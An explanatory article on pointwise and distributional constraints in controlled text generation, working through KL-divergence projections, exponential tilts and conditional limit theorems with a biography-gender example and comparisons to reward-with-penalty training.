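# Pointwise and distributional constraints in controlled text generation

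## What is the difference between constraining every text and constraining the whole output?

Controlled text generation means making a language model write texts with chosen properties, such as a topic, a tone or the absence of insults. It usually starts from a pretrained model like OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which learned to write fluently from a large body of web text. The difficulty is adding the wanted property without making the text less fluent.

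A pointwise constraint is a condition that every generated text must satisfy, such as being a sports biography. A distributional constraint applies to the output as a whole, such as a requirement that half of the biographies be about women. No single biography can satisfy or violate that requirement. Bans on toxic language are pointwise. Complaints about social bias are mostly distributional, because a model that writes about men nine times out of ten may be a problem even if there is nothing wrong with any one biography of a man.

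### Texts, features and moments

In use, a language model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, including a marker that ends the text. The product of these probabilities along a text is the probability of the text as a whole:

a(x) = a(x₁) · a(x₂ | x₁) · … · a(end | x₁ … xₙ)

If the steps of a very short text have probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the text has probability 0.009, the product of these. A text of a hundred tokens at 0.3 each has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. Any particular text is therefore very improbable, but the probabilities of all texts add up to 1, so the model amounts to a probability distribution over complete texts. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) first defines a language model this way, then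 derives the next-token probabilities. The whole-text view is convenient for questions of control because many properties of interest can be judged only once a text is finished. The pretrained model's distribution over texts is the base model, a(x), and p is any other distribution that might replace it.

A feature, φ(x), is a number computed from one text, x. It is often 1 if the text has some property and 0 if not, but it can also be graded, like a sentiment score between 0 and 1. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) tests features that include the presence of a given word, the presence of any word from a topic list, and a sentiment classifier's label.

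The expected value of a feature under a distribution is a moment:

E_p[φ] = Σₓ p(x) φ(x)

For a 0/1 feature, the moment is the share of texts with the property. Khalifa and colleagues found that about 8 in 100,000 texts from GPT-2 contain the word "Wikileaks", so the moment of that feature under GPT-2 is about 0.00008. Controlling the model means choosing a different value, the target moment μ̄, and looking for a distribution p with E_p[φ] = μ̄.

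### Three requirements for one model

Suppose that a base model writes biographies of four kinds, with these probabilities:

| | About a woman | About a man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Other | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but they are close to a real case. Khalifa and colleagues found that only around 7% of the biographies generated by a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies were about women, and 19.5% were about sports.

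With one feature for sports and one for women, the publisher's wishes become equations:

- All texts are about sports: E_p[φ_sports] = 1.
- Half of all texts are about women: E_p[φ_women] = 0.5.
- Both at once: E_p[φ_sports] = 1 and E_p[φ_women] = 0.5.

A set like the last one, with both pointwise and distributional members, goes by the name of hybrid constraints.

It may look odd to write "every text" as a statement about an average. The step is legitimate because 1 is the largest value that a 0/1 feature can take. The shortfall of the average from 1 is

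1 − E_p[φ] = Σₓ p(x) (1 − φ(x))

and no term of this sum is negative. The sum can be zero only if every term is zero, that is, only if p gives probability zero to every text that lacks the property. There is no way for some texts to make up for others, as there would be with a pupil's marks, because no text can score above 1. The same reasoning covers prohibitions, with a target moment of 0. Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021), in a plain-language account of their method, treat the mean as something to tune: set to 1.0 it binds each sample, and set lower it gives distributional control.

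The argument fails at 0.5. No single text has a φ_women of 0.5, so the average meets the target only if biographies of women and men balance. Even a target of 0.999 is distributional, because it requires the model to break the rule in one text out of a thousand on average. Graded features leave the model more freedom, since a mean sentiment score of 0.5 could come from a model that writes only lukewarm reviews or from one that alternates between very positive and very negative ones.

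The three requirements also differ in how much they determine. Together, "all sports" and "half women" fix all four shares in the table at 0.5 for sportswomen, 0.5 for sportsmen, and 0 for the other two groups. "Half women" alone allows any number of the women, from none to all, to be in sports. "All sports" alone leaves the share of women open. A pointwise constraint can also worsen an imbalance in an attribute it does not cover. The easiest way for the publisher to meet "all sports" is to discard every biography that is not about sports, but then only 0.01/0.20 = 5% of the remaining biographies are about women, half the original share.

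"Pointwise" has a different meaning in the neighbouring field of constrained learning. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) and *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) use it for a limit on a model's loss at (almost) every training example. Such a limit applies to the data the model learns from and does not by itself constrain every text the model generates.

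### Measuring the distance from the base model

Since most sets of constraints leave something open, many distributions comply with them, and some of these are useless. Khalifa and colleagues remark that full satisfaction of a pointwise constraint is trivial for anyone who does not care about quality or variety: the model need only print one compliant sentence for ever. The moment of the sports feature would be a perfect 1. A second quantity has to register the damage, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model:

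D(p‖a) = Σₓ p(x) log (p(x) / a(x))

The ratio p(x)/a(x) is how many times likelier a text x is under p than under a. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over texts drawn from p, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero if p and a are identical and positive otherwise. For a model that always prints the hundred-token text whose probability under the base model is 5 × 10⁻⁵³, the divergence is about 120 nats.

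A milder change gives each of the four kinds of biography a share of 0.25 and keeps the relative probabilities of texts within each kind the same. The resulting distribution meets the requirement that half the biographies be about women, at a divergence of 0.87 nats, but it is not the nearest distribution that does so.

The order of the arguments matters. For the same pair of distributions, D(a‖p), which averages over texts from the base model, is 0.56 nats, while D(p‖a) is 0.87. Under pointwise constraints, p must give probability zero to texts that the base model produces, so D(a‖p) divides by zero and is infinite, while D(p‖a) stays finite. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *MaD-RL* when they trained models towards target distributions in which some categories had a share of exactly zero. For the direction that divides by the target, they had to replace the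 zeros with small positive numbers.

Many papers call one direction of the divergence "forward" and the other "reverse", but not consistently, so only the written-out order of the arguments is reliable. Khalifa and colleagues call D(p‖a) forward and D(π‖a) reverse, where π is the trained model that stands in for p.

### Testing the two kinds of constraint

One biography of a chemist refutes the claim that a model writes only about sports. Nothing so quick can confirm the claim. Suppose that a tester draws 1,000 biographies and all of them are about sports. The textbook confidence interval for a share p̂ in a sample of n is

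p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

and with p̂ = 1 its width is zero, as though the matter were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes this failure for benchmark scores, where a model can easily get every question right on a small test. A better tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, covers the true share at least as often as it promises, at the price of some caution. For 1,000 successes out of 1,000 the 95% interval runs from 99.63% to 100%. The model might still stray in 0.37% of its texts, or some 3,700 times in a million. Rare failures are simply hard to catch by sampling: a model that breaks the rule once in 10,000 texts will pass a test of 1,000 texts about nine times out of ten.

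No single text can violate the requirement that half of the biographies be about women. A model that meets it writes about a man half the time, and will occasionally produce ten such biographies in a row. Testing the requirement therefore takes a sample and a confidence interval. If 470 of 1,000 biographies are about women, the textbook formula, which works well for shares this far from 0 and 1, gives a 95% interval from 43.9% to 50.1%. The interval just includes the 50% target, so the sample is not firm evidence that the model misses it. If the share is still 47% in a sample of 10,000, the interval narrows to between 46.0% and 48.0%, and the tester can conclude that the model misses the target. Estimating the share to within one percentage point either way takes about 9,600 texts, and no sample of any size can show that it is exactly one half.

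A tester can apply both checks to the same sample, so hybrid constraints need no third kind of test. Evidence against a pointwise constraint can be conclusive, but evidence for or against a distributional constraint is always statistical.

### Where the idea comes from

The practice of choosing a distribution by its averages comes from physics. The physicist Edwin Jaynes built on the work of Claude Shannon, who had defined the entropy of a distribution, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), as a measure of uncertainty. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), Jaynes considered cases where only certain averages of a system are known. He proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among all those with these averages, which he described as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

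This rule has the same form as the problem of controlled generation. If u is the uniform distribution over N possibilities, then D(p‖u) = log N − H(p), so maximising entropy means staying as close as possible to uniform. When a pretrained language model replaces u, the rule becomes to meet the averages while otherwise staying as close as possible to the model. Text needs this substitution because a uniform distribution over strings of tokens produces gibberish. The averages, which Jaynes treated as known facts, become requirements set by the person steering the model.

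The intermediate step came from speech recognition. Language models of the 1990s typically predicted each word from the two before it. In *Efficient sampling and feature selection in whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999) objected that this scheme is badly suited to expressing properties of a whole sentence, and they modelled the probability of the entire sentence directly, from a "bag of features". In *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999) allowed any computable property of a sentence as a feature. They generated an artificial corpus from a three-word model, compared it with the real training corpus, and kept the grammatical features whose frequencies differed significantly. They found 6,798 such features in a collection of conversational speech, but the gains in prediction and recognition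 accuracy were small. The procedure is relevant here because it measures a model's faults as wrong averages over whole sentences.

*Whole-sentence exponential language models* (Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu, 2001) continued this line. Khalifa and colleagues found it only while preparing the final version of their own paper, and they acknowledge that it had already used the same mathematical family for global control over texts, without neural networks. Their paper added a large pretrained network as the base model, let the user choose the target moments, and allowed pointwise and distributional constraints in one specification. To their knowledge, no earlier framework for controlled generation was as general.

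They wanted it because of bias. Most earlier methods of control scored each output by itself and trained the model to raise its average score, and a score of that kind cannot pick out a proportion. Suppose that every biography of a woman earns a reward r_w and every biography of a man a reward r_m. If s is the share of women, the average reward is

s · r_w + (1 − s) · r_m

which is a straight line in s. Its highest point is at s = 1 or at s = 0, unless the two rewards are equal, in which case every share does equally well. No choice of rewards makes one half the best answer. Elsahar and colleagues put the practical consequence bluntly: the older methods can only impose a wanted sentiment on all outputs, and that introduces another bias instead of removing the first.

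Recent training methods that score each output independently can still skew the overall mix of outputs. Kulkarni and colleagues prepared a small Qwen model to write solutions to mathematics problems in five languages about equally often, then trained it further with a reward only for correct answers. The model drifted into Chinese on one set of problems and Spanish on another. To fix this, they made each solution's reward depend on how common its language was among the other solutions sampled for the same problem, so solutions were no longer scored independently.

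A filter can enforce either kind of constraint, but setting one up for the whole output can also require knowing the base model's shares. To get only sports biographies, the publisher can draw texts from the base model and discard the others, which takes five draws per usable text on average. This filter only needs to check each text by itself. A filter can also produce half women if it keeps every biography of a woman and each biography of a man with probability 1/9. That probability comes from the base model's shares of women and men, 0.10 and 0.90, and for a model with 7% women it would have to be about 1/13. Similarly, when a per-text reward is combined with a penalty for moving away from the base model, the best share can be an intermediate one, but the reward size needed to get that share also depends on the base model's shares.

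## Which distribution meets the targets while changing the model least?

Countless distributions over biographies put women in exactly half of them. The natural choice is the one closest to the base model, which is the solution of this problem:

minimise D(p‖a) subject to E_p[φ] = μ̄

The solution is called the information projection of a onto C, the set of compliant distributions. With several features, φ(x) and μ̄ are lists with one number per feature, and λ·φ(x) means λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, pose the same problem for models that generate images and protein structures. A protein model, for example, may produce helices at a frequency atypical of natural proteins.

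### Deriving the exponential tilt

The usual way to minimise something under side conditions is the method of Lagrange multipliers. It puts an adjustable price on each condition, adds the priced conditions to the quantity being minimised, and looks for a point where all the slopes are zero. The unknowns here are the probabilities p(x), one for each text. With price λ on the moment conditions and price ν on the condition that probabilities add up to 1, the combined expression is

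Σₓ p(x) log (p(x)/a(x)) − λ·(Σₓ p(x) φ(x) − μ̄) − ν (Σₓ p(x) − 1)

Its slope with respect to the probability of one particular text x is

log (p(x)/a(x)) + 1 − λ·φ(x) − ν

Setting this to zero gives p(x) = a(x) · exp(λ·φ(x)) · exp(ν − 1). The last factor is the same for every text, so it only has to make the total come to 1, and the result is

p(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x)) / Z, with Z = Σₓ a(x) exp(λ·φ(x))

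This is the exponential tilt of the base model. The normalising constant Z follows from λ, so the only unknowns left are the coefficients, one per constraint, which have to be set so that the moments hit their targets. The divergence also becomes easy to write down. Since log (p(x)/a(x)) equals λ·φ(x) − log Z, averaging over p gives

D(p‖a) = λ·μ̄ − log Z

To see what the tilt leaves alone, compare two texts x and x′:

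p(x)/p(x′) = a(x)/a(x′) · exp(λ·(φ(x) − φ(x′)))

If the two texts have equal feature values, the exponential is 1 and their relative probability doesn't change. A garbled biography of a woman that was a million times less likely than a well-written one is still a million times less likely. The tilt therefore keeps the base model's fluency without any feature for fluency.

### Half women, worked out

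With one feature, φ_women, the tilt multiplies the weight of each biography of a woman by e^λ and leaves the weight of each biography of a man as it was. The base shares are 0.10 and 0.90, so the new share of women is

0.10 e^λ / (0.10 e^λ + 0.90)

This equals one half when e^λ = 9, so λ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The normalising constant is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so every biography of a woman becomes 9/1.8 = 5 times as likely as before, and every biography of a man becomes 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56 times as likely.

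| | Base model | Factor | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, woman | 0.01 | 5 | 0.050 |
| Sports, man | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.106 |
| Other, woman | 0.09 | 5 | 0.450 |
| Other, man | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.394 |

The divergence is 0.5 · ln 9 − ln 1.8 ≈ 0.51 nats. The even split, which gave each kind of biography a share of 0.25, met the same requirement with a divergence of 0.87 nats.

The base model writes about sports in 21% of its biographies of men and 10% of its biographies of women. The tilt leaves both rates unchanged, but the overall share of sports falls from 20% to 15.6% because more of the biographies are now about women. The tilt preserves proportions among texts with equal feature values, but it can change the overall share of a property that has no feature of its own.

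The filter that keeps every biography of a woman and one in nine biographies of men produces exactly this distribution. The ratio of its two acceptance probabilities is 9, which equals e^λ.

### Why no other compliant distribution is closer

The calculation with slopes only produces a candidate. It does not rule out a better distribution elsewhere, and it takes for granted that no probability is zero. A direct argument settles the matter. Let p be a tilt that meets the targets, and let c be any other distribution that meets them. Then

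D(c‖a) − D(c‖p) = Σₓ c(x) log (p(x)/a(x)) = Σₓ c(x) (λ·φ(x) − log Z) = λ·μ̄ − log Z = D(p‖a)

The third step is the important one. The average of φ under c is μ̄ whichever compliant c one picks, so the sum comes out the same for all of them. Rearranged, this is the Pythagorean identity:

D(c‖a) = D(c‖p) + D(p‖a)

The term D(c‖p) is never negative, and it is zero only if c and p are identical. So every other compliant distribution is farther from the base model than p is, which makes p the unique solution.

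In the example, the even split is 0.36 nats from the tilt and the tilt is 0.51 nats from the base model, which add up to the 0.87 nats found before. The name comes from Pythagoras's theorem, with divergence in place of squared length. Here p is the foot of the perpendicular from a to the flat set C. Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, developed this geometry without using Lagrange multipliers. He also warned that "intuition should be used with caution", since the divergence is not symmetric and is not a true distance. The identity holds for any finite number of constraints, but he gave an example showing that it can fail with infinitely many.

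Some requirements are inequalities, such as "at least half of the biographies are about women". The compliant distributions then form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them also complies. For closed convex sets, Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, prove that the projection is still unique and that

D(c‖a) ≥ D(c‖p) + D(p‖a)

The projection for "at least half" is the same tilt as for "exactly half", because raising the share of women above half only increases the divergence. At 60% women, it would be 0.75 nats.

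### When some texts must disappear

With any finite coefficient, the tilt leaves some probability on texts that aren't sports biographies, because an exponential is never zero. To cover pointwise, distributional and hybrid constraints with one result, Khalifa and colleagues used a theorem from Csiszár and Shields. It assumes that the set of texts is finite, which a limit on length guarantees, that the base model gives every text nonzero probability, and that at least one distribution satisfies the constraints.

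Let X_C be the set of texts to which at least one compliant distribution gives a positive probability. In the form in which Khalifa and colleagues use it, the theorem has three parts:

- The information projection exists, is unique, and equals a(x) exp(λ·φ(x))/Z on X_C and zero elsewhere.
- Ordinary tilts, without the restriction to X_C, can approximate it as closely as one likes.
- The Pythagorean identity holds for every compliant c.

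The restriction removes only the texts it has to. If p gave probability zero to a text x that some compliant distribution c can produce, we could replace a small fraction t of p with c. The mixture would still comply, and it would give x probability t·c(x). The contribution of x to the divergence would be t·c(x) · log (t·c(x)/a(x)), where the logarithm falls without bound as t shrinks. All the other changes are roughly proportional to t, so for small enough t the mixture would be closer to the base model than p, which contradicts the assumption that p was closest.

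To approximate the exact solution, Csiszár and Shields move the targets slightly towards the base model's moments, from μ̄ to (1 − 1/n) μ̄ + (1/n) E_a[φ]. With n = 1,000, "all sports and half women" becomes 99.92% sports and 49.96% women. Mixing a distribution that meets the original targets with the base model in the same proportions meets the softened targets and gives every text some probability. The softened targets therefore don't force any text to have zero probability, and the projection is an ordinary tilt. As n grows, these tilts approach the exact solution, and the coefficient on sports grows without limit.

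If all the constraints are pointwise, the exponential drops out. Suppose that each feature is 1 for compliant texts. Then X_C contains exactly the texts that pass every test, and exp(λ·φ(x)) is the same number for all of them and cancels against Z. What remains is

p(x) = a(x)/Z if x complies, and 0 otherwise

where Z is now the share of compliant texts under the base model. This is the base model conditioned on compliance, and a filter that discards the other texts draws from it. The divergence is log (1/Z), which for "all sports" is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats.

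Distributional constraints can also exclude texts in combination. If half of the biographies must be about women and half must be about sportswomen, biographies of women in other fields must have probability zero. Such interactions can make X_C hard to work out by hand, so Khalifa and colleagues prefer to approximate the distribution with ordinary tilts whenever some constraints are distributional.

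For the hybrid of "all sports" and "half women", X_C is the set of sports biographies. The base weights in it are 0.01 for women and 0.19 for men, so equal shares require e^λ = 19 and λ = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. The divergence is

0.5 · ln (0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · ln (0.5/0.19) ≈ 2.44 nats

The constraints fix the shares of the four kinds at 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The projection sets the probabilities within each kind, and it keeps the relative probabilities of any two biographies of sportswomen as they were in the base model. Meeting both constraints requires a KL divergence of 2.44 nats from the base model, which is 0.32 more than the sum for "all sports" alone (1.61) and "half women" alone (0.51). The difference arises because women are rarer among the base model's sports biographies than among its biographies in general.

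### Adding constraints later

Suppose the publisher has already computed the distribution in which half the biographies are about women, and now wants all biographies to be about sports as well. The publisher can start from that distribution instead of going back to the base model, because projecting first onto the old constraints and then onto the old and new ones together gives the same result as projecting onto the full set at once. This property is called transitivity.

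The proof takes two uses of the Pythagorean identity. Let C′ be the set of distributions that meet all the constraints, old and new, so that C′ lies inside C. Let p be the projection of a onto C, and r the projection of p onto C′. For any c′ in C′,

D(c′‖a) = D(c′‖p) + D(p‖a) ≥ D(r‖p) + D(p‖a) = D(r‖a)

The equalities hold because c′ and r both belong to C, and the inequality holds because r is the member of C′ closest to p. So no member of C′ is closer to the base model than r.

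The publisher's figures confirm this. Going from the base model to half women changes the distribution by 0.51 nats, and going on to the hybrid adds another 1.93. In the other order, requiring "all sports" changes it by 1.61 nats, and then balancing women and men adds 0.83. Both routes end at the same distribution and add up to 2.44 nats.

The later stage has to impose the old constraints again. If the publisher took the distribution with half women and discarded everything but sports, the share of women would drop to 0.050/0.156, or 32%. For the same reason, the old coefficients are only a starting point. Khalifa and colleagues write that old coefficients can be directly reused when constraints are added, but here the coefficient on women has to rise from ln 9 to ln 19. An old coefficient stays the same only if the new constraint doesn't change the moment that coefficient controls.

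Even so, it helps to start from p. By the Pythagorean identity, any distribution that meets the full set of constraints is closer to p than to the base model a, by exactly D(p‖a). Khalifa and colleagues expect the same advantage for a language model trained to imitate p, but they note that there is no formal guarantee because the model only approximates p.

Projecting onto C also corrects a model that someone has already steered on the same features by the wrong amount. Every ordinary tilt of the base model on those features has the same projection onto C, because tilting twice is the same as tilting once with the sum of the coefficients. For example, a model already tilted towards women with λ = 1 needs a further 1.20 to meet the target, which gives the same distribution as tilting the base model with λ = 2.20.

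### A large batch that meets the target by luck

So far the case for D(p‖a) has rested on convenient mathematics. The conditional limit theorem gives the choice a more concrete meaning. Suppose we draw batches of n texts from the unsteered base model and keep only the batches whose average feature value equals μ̄. If we pick one text at random from a kept batch, its distribution approaches the exponential tilt as n grows.

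With a single 0/1 feature, the agreement is exact at any batch size. In a batch of ten biographies with five about women, a randomly chosen biography has probability one half of being about a woman. If it is, it follows the base model's distribution over biographies of women. The chosen biography's overall distribution is therefore the tilt with e^λ = 9.

For other features the theorem is a statement about large n. Vasicek (1980), in *A Conditional Law of Large Numbers*, proved that the frequencies within such batches converge when the number of possible outcomes is finite, and Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, proved the version for a single draw. Their argument compares batches from the base model with batches from the tilt p. The probability of a particular batch under the tilt is

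p(x₁) · … · p(xₙ) = a(x₁) · … · a(xₙ) · exp(λ·(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ))) / Zⁿ

If the batch has average μ̄, the exponential is exp(n λ·μ̄), whatever the individual texts are. Tilting therefore multiplies the probability of every qualifying batch by the same factor, so once the other batches are discarded, it makes no difference whether the remaining ones came from the base model or from the tilt. Under the tilt, μ̄ is the expected average. Learning that a large batch has its expected average reveals almost nothing about any one text in it, so each text follows p.

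Such batches are rare, and their probability shrinks roughly like exp(−n D(p‖a)) as the batch size n grows. This follows from Sanov's theorem, which describes how often samples look unlike their source. About one batch of ten biographies in 670 contains exactly five women. For a batch of 1,000 with exactly 500 women, the probability is about 4 × 10⁻²²⁴, so it is impractical to steer a model by sampling until such a batch appears.

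The same formula also explains why the tilt is the most likely way to meet the target. A batch with half women could have any mix of sports and other fields. But the log-probability of a batch with the even split of 0.25 per kind falls by 0.87 nats per text, compared with 0.51 for a batch that matches the tilt. At 1,000 texts, the even split is less likely by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁵. Nearly all batches that meet the target by chance are therefore close to the tilt, which has the smallest D(p‖a) of the distributions that meet it.

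The theorem holds only under certain conditions. It fails in an example from Van Campenhout and Cover, where a feature can only be 0, π or 5, so the average of a batch can equal π only if every value is π. Requiring the average to fall within an interval avoids this problem. If the base model's own average lies outside the interval, the limit is the tilt whose average equals the nearer endpoint, which matches the answer for "at least half women".

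Csiszár proved a stronger version in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984), and his later survey, *Information Theoretic Methods in Probability and Statistics*, contains a short proof that goes back to the Pythagorean inequality. Write Q for the joint distribution of all n texts in a lucky batch and pⁿ for n independent draws from p. Then

−log Pr(the batch complies) ≥ D(Q‖pⁿ) + n D(p‖a)

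When we divide both sides by n, the left side tends to D(p‖a) by Sanov's theorem, so D(Q‖pⁿ)/n must tend to zero. For finite sets, it follows that any fixed number of texts from the batch behave, in the limit, like independent draws from p (Csiszár, Cover and Choi, 1987, *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning*).

If the average is the only thing to be changed, the tilt is what the base model itself produces when its average happens to meet the target. Any other distribution that meets the target adds a preference that comes from neither the base model nor the target. The theorem supports this claim, but it doesn't prove anything about what readers need or what anyone should want.

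### Other measures of change

How much depends on the choice of divergence? For a single 0/1 feature, less than one might think. Csiszár and Shields describe a large class, the f-divergences, of the form

D_f(p‖a) = Σₓ a(x) f(p(x)/a(x))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = t log t gives D(p‖a), f(t) = −log t gives D(a‖p), and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence familiar from statistics. They all have the property that sorting texts into groups and comparing only the group totals can never increase the divergence. If p keeps the base model's proportions within each group, nothing is lost by the sorting. So when the constraint fixes the totals and nothing else, as "half women" does, keeping the proportions is optimal for every f-divergence, and all three examples lead to the same distribution.

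Using a measure outside this class can make the generated text much worse. Under the sum of squared differences, Σₓ (p(x) − a(x))², the smallest change that raises the share of women adds the same small amount of probability to every string that counts as a biography of a woman, however improbable it was before. Nearly all of these strings are clumsy or garbled, so they would receive most of the added probability.

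Squared differences allow projection in stages, but the χ²-divergence does not. Its solutions multiply a(x) by a factor linear in the features, and the product of two linear factors is not generally linear, whereas the product of two exponential factors is always exponential. *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* classifies divergences by such properties, including transitivity and a scaling property that leads to the f-divergences. Among measures that sum one term per text, D(p‖a) is the only one, apart from constant multiples, that both keeps proportions and allows projection in stages.

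Other attempts to single out D(p‖a) have been less successful. *Relative α-Entropy Minimizers Subject to Linear Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes a family of divergences that also have the Pythagorean property, but whose minimisers follow a power law instead of an exponential. In *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, Jizba and Korbel (2019) showed that the axioms John Shore and Rodney Johnson proposed for maximum entropy as a method of inference are satisfied by a considerably wider class of entropies than researchers had thought. Smith and colleagues justify their choice more modestly, on the grounds that D(p‖a) is tractable for several kinds of generative model.

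### Why not the opposite order?

Pointwise constraints make D(a‖p) infinite, because they require p to be zero for some texts that a can produce, and D(a‖p) divides by p. Its smallest attainable value is 5.0 nats when 99.9% of texts must be about sports, 10.6 nats at 99.9999%, and infinite at 100%. At 100%, D(a‖p) is infinite for every distribution that meets the constraint, including one that always produces the same sentence, so it can't be used to choose among them. The smallest attainable D(p‖a), by contrast, levels off at 1.61 nats as the required share approaches 100%.

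For distributional constraints D(a‖p) usually stays finite but leads to a different family. Grendár (2006), in *Conditioning by Rare Sources*, shows that the solutions have the form

p(x) = a(x) / (1 − θ·(φ(x) − μ̄))

where the weights θ play the part of λ. With "half women" the weight is 1.6, the factors are again 5 and 0.56, and the two orders agree. They part company when a feature has more than two values. Grendár's example has four outcomes, numbered 1 to 4, with base probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. They could be the star ratings in a model's product reviews, which average 3.4. The target is an average of 1.7.

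| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| Smallest D(p‖a) | 0.619 | 0.192 | 0.060 | 0.130 |
| Smallest D(a‖p) | 0.705 | 0.073 | 0.039 | 0.183 |

The exponential tilt multiplies the weight by the same factor, about 0.31, for each additional star. The solution for D(a‖p) keeps more of the four-star reviews, because they make up most of the base model's output and making them rare therefore carries a large penalty. It then has to shift more of the remaining reviews to one star to reach the target average.

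Each order has its own limit theorem, and the two theorems apply to different problems. In Grendár's, the data are fixed and the source is unknown. The observed outcomes have frequencies a, the source is known to meet the constraint, and the problem is to identify it. If every candidate source has some prior probability, the posterior probability concentrates around the distribution p with the smallest D(a‖p) as the number of observations grows. In the four-outcome example, with all sources equally likely beforehand, the probability that the source lies within 0.1 of that distribution is 87% after 50 observations and 99.9% after 300. In controlled generation, the base model is known and the publisher wants unusual output from it, so the other theorem applies and the limit is the exponential tilt.

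## How does a hard constraint differ from a very strong preference?

A publisher who wants a model to write only sports biographies can forbid all others, or can reward sports so heavily that the model hardly ever writes about anything else. A reader of a few hundred biographies would probably notice no difference. But the reward still leaves other biographies possible, though rare, and the publisher has to know something about the base model to set it.

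### Conditioning on compliance

Recall that if all the constraints are pointwise, the closest compliant distribution is the base model conditioned on compliance. Let b(x) be 1 for texts that pass every test and 0 for the others, and let Z = Σₓ a(x) b(x) be the share of compliant texts under the base model. Then

p(x) = a(x) b(x) / Z

A short proof by Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, needs neither Lagrange multipliers nor a limit on the length of texts. Let c be any compliant distribution. It gives probability only to texts with b(x) = 1, and for those texts p(x) = a(x)/Z, so

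D(c‖p) = Σₓ c(x) log (Z c(x)/a(x)) = log Z + D(c‖a)

Rearranging gives D(c‖a) = D(c‖p) − log Z. Since D(c‖p) is zero when c is p and positive otherwise, p is the unique closest distribution, and its divergence from the base model is −log Z.

The divergence is again 1.61 nats for sports biographies. It is 9.4 nats for texts containing the word "Wikileaks", which make up about 8 in 100,000 of GPT-2's output. The divergence grows only logarithmically as a property becomes rarer, so it is moderate even for a very rare property.

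Conditioning preserves the relative odds of texts that satisfy the constraint, so the model's mistakes remain as likely relative to its correct statements as they were before, unless the constraint excludes those mistakes.

### The limit of ever stronger tilts

An exponential tilt with a finite λ only makes sports biographies more likely. To bring their share from 0.2 to s, it needs

λ = ln (s/(1 − s)) + ln 4

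where ln 4 comes from the base odds of four to one against sports.

| Share of sports | λ | Other biographies per million | D(p‖a), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.58 | 100,000 | 1.15 |
| 99% | 5.98 | 10,000 | 1.54 |
| 99.9% | 8.29 | 1,000 | 1.600 |
| 99.9999% | 15.20 | 1 | 1.609 |
| 100% | infinite | 0 | 1.609 |

Each additional nine in the required share, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds about 2.30 to λ, so λ has no upper limit. The divergence, however, levels off at ln 5 ≈ 1.61. This is possible because λ is the slope of the divergence as the required share rises. Near 100% the slope is very steep, but the share has so little left to rise that the divergence stays finite.

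With a finite λ, a text that violates the constraint can still be more likely than one that satisfies it, if the base model favors it strongly enough. A λ of 8.29 multiplies the weight of every sports biography by about 4,000. If a chemist's biography is 10,000 times likelier than a goalkeeper's under the base model, it is still 2.5 times likelier after the tilt. Conditioning on sports biographies gives the chemist's biography probability zero, however likely it was under the base model.

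The divergence between the 99.9% tilt and the conditioned model is 0.001 nats when averaged over texts from the conditioned model. It is infinite when averaged over texts from the tilt, because the tilt produces some texts that the conditioned model never does. Someone who cares about typical output can treat the two models as the same, unless a single violation would be a disaster.

Kim and colleagues point out that standard fine-tuning never sets a token's probability to exactly zero, so any text that was possible before is still possible afterwards. This applies to proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), two common ways of training on rewards and preferences. A strict guarantee therefore needs something that acts during generation, such as a filter.

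### Reward with and without a penalty

Suppose a trainer rewards each text with b(x), which is 1 if the text complies and 0 otherwise, and maximises the average reward. The average is the share of compliant texts, so every distribution that produces only compliant texts scores 1, including one that repeats a single sentence. The objective therefore does not favour the conditioned base model over the others.

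The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. With a reward r(x) and a penalty of weight β, the objective is

E_p[r] − β D(p‖a)

Define q(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z_β, where Z_β makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting q into the objective turns it into

β log Z_β − β D(p‖q)

The first term doesn't depend on p, so the best choice is p = q. Here q is an exponential tilt, and if r(x) = b(x), its coefficient is λ = 1/β. As long as the rewards are finite, q gives some probability to every text that the base model can produce, including those that violate the constraint.

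The violation rate depends on the base model as well as on β. With β = 0.1 (λ = 10), the tilt produces 99.98% sports biographies. When the target is instead the word "Wikileaks", the same reward and penalty produce it in only 64% of texts, because the word is rare in GPT-2's output. Conditioning gives 100% in both cases without any adjustment.

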